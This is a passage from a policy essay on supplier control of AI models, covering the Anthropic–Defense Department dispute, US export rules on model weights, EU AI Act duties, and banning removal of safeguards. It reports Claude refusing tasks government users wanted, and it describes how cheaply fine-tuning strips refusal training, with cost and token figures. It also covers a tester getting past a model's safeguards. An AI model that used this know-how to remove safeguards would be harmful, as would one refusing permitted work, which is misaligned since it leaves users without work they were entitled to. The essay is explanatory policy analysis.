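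The protection can also fail without anyone opening the chip, as Blaze showed with Clipper. Attestation is a much better design than Clipper's, but the approved software must still have no flaws that let a customer read the memory from inside. The model's answers also leave the protected memory, so a customer could use them to train another model.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

These safeguards depend on the supplier wanting to keep them. In 2026 an unusually powerful customer, the US Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War), demanded that Anthropic lift restrictions on Claude.

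American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the defence department was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

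Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On surveillance, he objected that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

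According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the department held that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a policy institute that sides with the department, adds that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An army has good reason to want to know in advance what its equipment will do. But under the department's standard, the only limits are those the law sets at the time, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance.

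At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

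Negotiations continued after the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the department's judgement that Claude posed a security risk,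 and left it to the President and the Secretary to weigh such risks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The label stands until that court rules otherwise. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

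### A contract or a lock

The restrictions at the centre of the dispute were in Anthropic's usage policy, which the district court found the company could not enforce by technical means on the department's systems. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The special government version of Claude kept a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

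In his memo justifying the label, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access and was relying instead on distrust of the company.

Claude's training, by contrast, goes wherever the weights go. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. The district court treated the best-known case, at the CDC, as a minor problem that Anthropic had quickly fixed. Both descriptions may be fair, because a refusal that a disease agency can sort out over a few weeks might be intolerable during a battle.

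OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows all lawful purposes and ties surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and policy. OpenAI says its restrictions are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and because its own security-cleared staff are involved. It also said that Anthropic should not have received the label.

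So the department accepted more technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic ever had. This suggests that it objected mainly to a supplier setting limits beyond the law, however those limits were enforced. OpenAI's arrangement is a stronger safeguard on paper, because a filter can block requests that a contract clause can only prohibit, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. For example, a filter can detect a request to match names with addresses, but may not detect whether the purpose is a lawful investigation or mass surveillance.

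The dispute also showed that a customer can try to get round a hosted safeguard without technical skill, by threatening the supplier, who is like the person who knows the combination to Schneier's safe. Anthropic did not give in, but it said in evidence to the appeals court that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars were at risk. A smaller company might not have survived losses on that scale.

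In the end the department substituted other companies' models for Claude. Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to them by 10 September. Anthropic's restrictions therefore held for Claude, but they only delayed the department by some months and did not determine what it could do with AI.

Even this substitution was incomplete. The district court cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defence against hackers. A supplier can evidently keep its conditions more easily when nobody else sells the same capability.

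### What customers give up

Supplier control reduces privacy for honest customers. A filter has to scan what they write, and monitoring for repeated misuse requires keeping records. This may rule out a hosted model for a hospital or a law firm. Encrypted weights avoid the problem only because the supplier gives up most of its monitoring, so protecting customers' privacy makes misuse harder to catch.

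Customers also risk losing the service suddenly. After the President's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. In this case the customers' own government cut them off, and Anthropic had offered to help with a smooth handover. But customers could also lose access because the supplier cuts them off or its computers fail. Encrypted weights carry the same risk if the machine needs new keys regularly. A hospital, for example, could lose the use of its model if the key service failed overnight.

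Contractors had to work out what the ban covered. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court the label would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. Hegseth's announcement had been much broader, covering all commercial activity.

Dependence on one supplier is easier to reduce. Michael said it was a mistake for the department to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it, and the department now uses several. Using several models protects a customer against price rises, outages and political disputes. It also weakens every supplier's restrictions, because the customer can give each task to the model that restricts it least.

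## Export rules and other laws on released model weights, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over what a supplier may withhold from its own government. Other laws concern what a supplier may send to foreigners and whether it may publish a model's weights. The US government has tried twice to put AI models under export control, first with a rule about weights and then with a letter to one company. Neither measure lasted, and neither applied to publicly downloadable weights.

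### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights are not public, if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That much training would take 10,000 H100 chips nearly ten months at 40 per cent of their top speed. BIS planned to refuse most applications, except for the United States' close partners. The entry also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

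BIS gave two main reasons for controlling model weights. Safeguards are easier to remove for someone who holds the weights, and a terrorist group that obtained them even once might keep the model's abilities permanently. Both reasons apply even more strongly to published weights, which anyone can download, but BIS exempted those because it knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold and judged the best ones to be weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation apps, and outsiders could examine the models for dangers.

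The exemption extended to customers' altered versions. Someone could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training to a published model, or more if the model was very large, without needing a licence to export the result. This was meant for useful fine-tuning, but it left ample room for removing safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, used about

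6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The allowance was about 1.6 million times larger. The same attack on a model with a trillion weights would still use less than a ten-thousandth of it.

BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore have loosened each time a better open-weight model was released. A Chinese company could have freed American companies from the licence requirement by publishing its weights. This is a sensible way to account for substitutes, but it means the control would have lasted only while closed models stayed ahead of open ones.

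On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The entry, 4E091, nevertheless stayed in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office later found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security was legally required to submit to Congress, which it had not done. In November 2026, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the original rule and also restricted rented chips. Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed 4E091.

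### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

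The two sides disagreed about the reason, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

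On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including for future models. GovCon Wire, a trade news site, reports four commitments, the first of which was to give the government access to models for testing before release. Since Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement, these were presumably not licence conditions that BIS could enforce in the usual way, but the government had leverage because it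 could reimpose the requirement with another letter.

Anthropic also trained new filters against the techniques in Amazon's report, and a federal testing centre tried to break them. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the filters block those techniques 99.9 per cent of the time, and that Anthropic expected them to block harmless programming requests more often too. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through, so Anthropic would still need to watch for people who keep trying.

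Because Anthropic held the weights, it could switch both models off within hours, repair the safeguard and switch them on again. For the same reason, one letter from the US government cut off customers worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute.

### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's computers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees.

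A model's answers are harder to classify. American export rules cover "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. But the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. To justify blocking every foreign user on these grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

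Past practice on access favours Anthropic. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's long-standing position that a company exports nothing when foreigners use commercial software on its American server, provided they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. BIS had also said in the 2025 rule that it was placing no new restrictions on using models over a network. 4E091 would not have applied to Fable's ordinary users even if the government had enforced it.

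Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably doesn't count as a "release". A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code, and BIS has said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

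The government's best reply is that a foreign company can use distillation, collecting enough of a model's answers to train its own. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working out source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously recover much of the source code this way, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover object code. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much cheaper than reconstructing source code, and a rival using it wants the model's ability, not a copy of its design.

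The essay also points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the restriction a week later, which made the question much less urgent. The November rule narrows BIS's old position for rented chips but does not, on its face, overturn it.

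### Controls after publication

Export law restricts published weights even less. American rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, and requiring a license for further downloads would make little sense when anyone can copy the file. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

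The most obvious time to control a model's weights is before publication, when one company still holds the only copy. Governments could also control the computing needed to run them. The weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro are free, but running 2.8 trillion of them takes expensive chips, and governments already control who can buy those. Chip controls do little about smaller models, and they get weaker as chips improve and developers fit the same abilities into fewer weights. The encryption case suggests a third option, in which a supplier that ships encrypted weights could need a licence to send the key, as exporters do for the codes that speed up frequency converters.

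A rule requiring a licence to publish model weights would probably be challenged in the United States under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. Encryption raised the same problem. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The full court set that ruling aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

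Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers learn from one another by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do publish weights, though, so that others can check their findings. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Courts have usually required such systems to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and a confidential letter that takes effect the same evening would fall far short of those requirements.

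### The case for leaving open models alone

Many critics also object to restrictions for practical reasons. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls would force developers to check every customer, which would end open access but do little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that defensive tools spread more widely with a healthy mix of open and closed models.

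In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat the June order as proof that export controls push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on a Chinese one. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026.

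Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody trains a large model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of Z.ai's release. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may not resemble other users. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, who do not count as foreign under these rules. This weakens Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument that, because up to 70 per cent of the leading laboratories' technical staff are foreign-born, a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of their engineers out of their own models.

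Still, the substitution argument is right for any model that has a good free equivalent abroad. If a customer can download GLM-5.2, stopping an American company from publishing a similar model protects nobody. The argument would not apply to an American model well ahead of every open-weight one, because a customer refused that model could not get an equivalent elsewhere. BIS used this distinction in 2025 to exempt weaker closed models, but did not apply it to the publication of weights.

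A piece in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. The European Union has tried a similar approach.

### What Europe asks of developers

The EU's AI Act does not ban publishing weights. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the EU gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

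In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can comply. Under the code, safeguards should be robust enough under attacks such as fine-tuning, and developers should take account of how they release the model. A filter that works well on a hosted model would therefore count for little on a released model if customers can delete the filter. Testers should also match what a realistic attacker could do. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is close to what this seems to require.

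The code sets no minimum for how difficult a safeguard must be to remove, so whether one is "robust enough" is a matter of judgement, as "easily" was for encryption. Weak refusals may be acceptable if a developer can show that the model is not dangerous without them. If the model is dangerous without them, it would be hard to argue that current tamper-resistant training is sufficient. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

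Someone who fine-tunes a model can become legally responsible for it too. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat the person as a new model's provider if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The provider's duties then cover only the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify, and removing safeguards is nowhere near. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attack used 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, or

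300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05 per cent

of the original training, about 600 times below the threshold. A company that spent months improving a model's Finnish could become its provider, while someone who removed every refusal in an afternoon would not.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, may also apply to those who alter released models. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market can be liable as its manufacturer. Liability depends on the change itself rather than the computation used to make it. But the directive provides compensation after harm has occurred, and it does not cover free software supplied outside commercial activity, which is how many altered models are distributed.

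### "Easily changed by the user"

The American encryption rules of 2000 asked more directly whether customers could remove a limit. They exempted mass-market products only if the encryption functions "cannot be easily changed by the user". We can apply the same test to an AI model's safeguards:

| What the customer receives | Could the user easily change the safeguard? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with refusal training | Yes | Removal cost under $200 for a 70-billion-weight model in 2023 |
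| Open weights with tamper-resistant training | Probably | The best defences last several hundred fine-tuning steps, which cost little |
| Open weights with filtered training data | Depends on the subject | Computing is cheap, but the missing material may be hard to find |
| Encrypted weights and approved software | Probably not | The user would have to defeat the hardware or find a flaw in the software |
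| Hosted model with fine-tuning | Sometimes | The supplier can audit the changes and filter the answers |
| Hosted model without fine-tuning | No | The user has nothing to change |

A developer could object that "the user" means an ordinary buyer. The encryption exemption was for products that people can install without much help, and most people who download a model don't know how to fine-tune it. This argument would be fair until someone posted an altered copy online, because an ordinary user could then get a model without refusals by downloading a different file. A lawyer might reply that this user has replaced the product rather than changed it, but a regulator would have little reason to care about the distinction.

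The other encryption tests are even less favourable to open weights. BIS treats dormant encryption as usable unless a "secure mechanism" keeps it switched off, and refusal training has no key or certificate to do this. Officials were also strict about products with an open interface, which let customers insert their own encryption after the review. Fine-tuning lets customers insert almost anything, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict them to changes it has signed.

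A fine-tunable open-weight model would fail if a regulator judged it by its refusals, because fine-tuning can remove them. Leaving material out of the model's training might satisfy a regulator, but only for subjects where that material is scarce. A workable rule would also need to replace "easily" with a number, as burglary ratings for safes do. For example, it could require that a skilled team with $100,000 and a month fail to restore a named ability. Nobody has shown that a safeguard in a large open-weight model would pass such a test.

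### Banning removal

A law could forbid people to remove safeguards without restricting the release of weights. American copyright law already bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works and selling tools for doing so. This ban might apply to encrypted weights, but it is a poor fit for refusal training, because the customer already has complete access to the model and usually a licence to modify it.

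A new law could ban removing safeguards, but nobody would see someone fine-tuning a model at home. The law would also have to distinguish deliberate removal from accidents, since training on harmless examples can weaken refusals too. A company whose AI tutor for schools lost its safeguards this way should not face the same penalty as someone who removed them to write malware. Researchers would need an exemption because they test safeguards by trying to remove them.

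Banning the tools that remove refusals would be even harder, because they are mostly the ordinary training software that hospitals and translators use. The frequency-converter rules work because a code that lifts a speed limit has no other use. A ban could cover collections of harmful examples or programs made specifically to remove refusals, but the 2023 experiments needed only ten examples, which anyone could write.

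Altered copies are easier to police because they circulate on the same public sites as the original models. Truth on the Market notes that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. If those sites took altered copies down, each customer would have to pay to have the safeguards removed or find a copy elsewhere. In the earlier example, where 1,000 people shared one $200 removal, the cost per person would rise from 20 cents to $200. That would discourage people who are only curious but not a criminal group, and copies would still spread through file sharing and foreign sites, as the American browser with strong encryption did in the 1990s.

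No US agency is clearly responsible for policing the removal of safeguards from released models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports, but a person who alters a model at home and keeps it has not exported anything. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, but most people who remove refusals fall far below its threshold for counting as developers. The most promising targets for enforcement are probably companies that run altered copies of very large models and sell access to them, because they need data centres, customers and a way to take payment, all of which investigators can trace.
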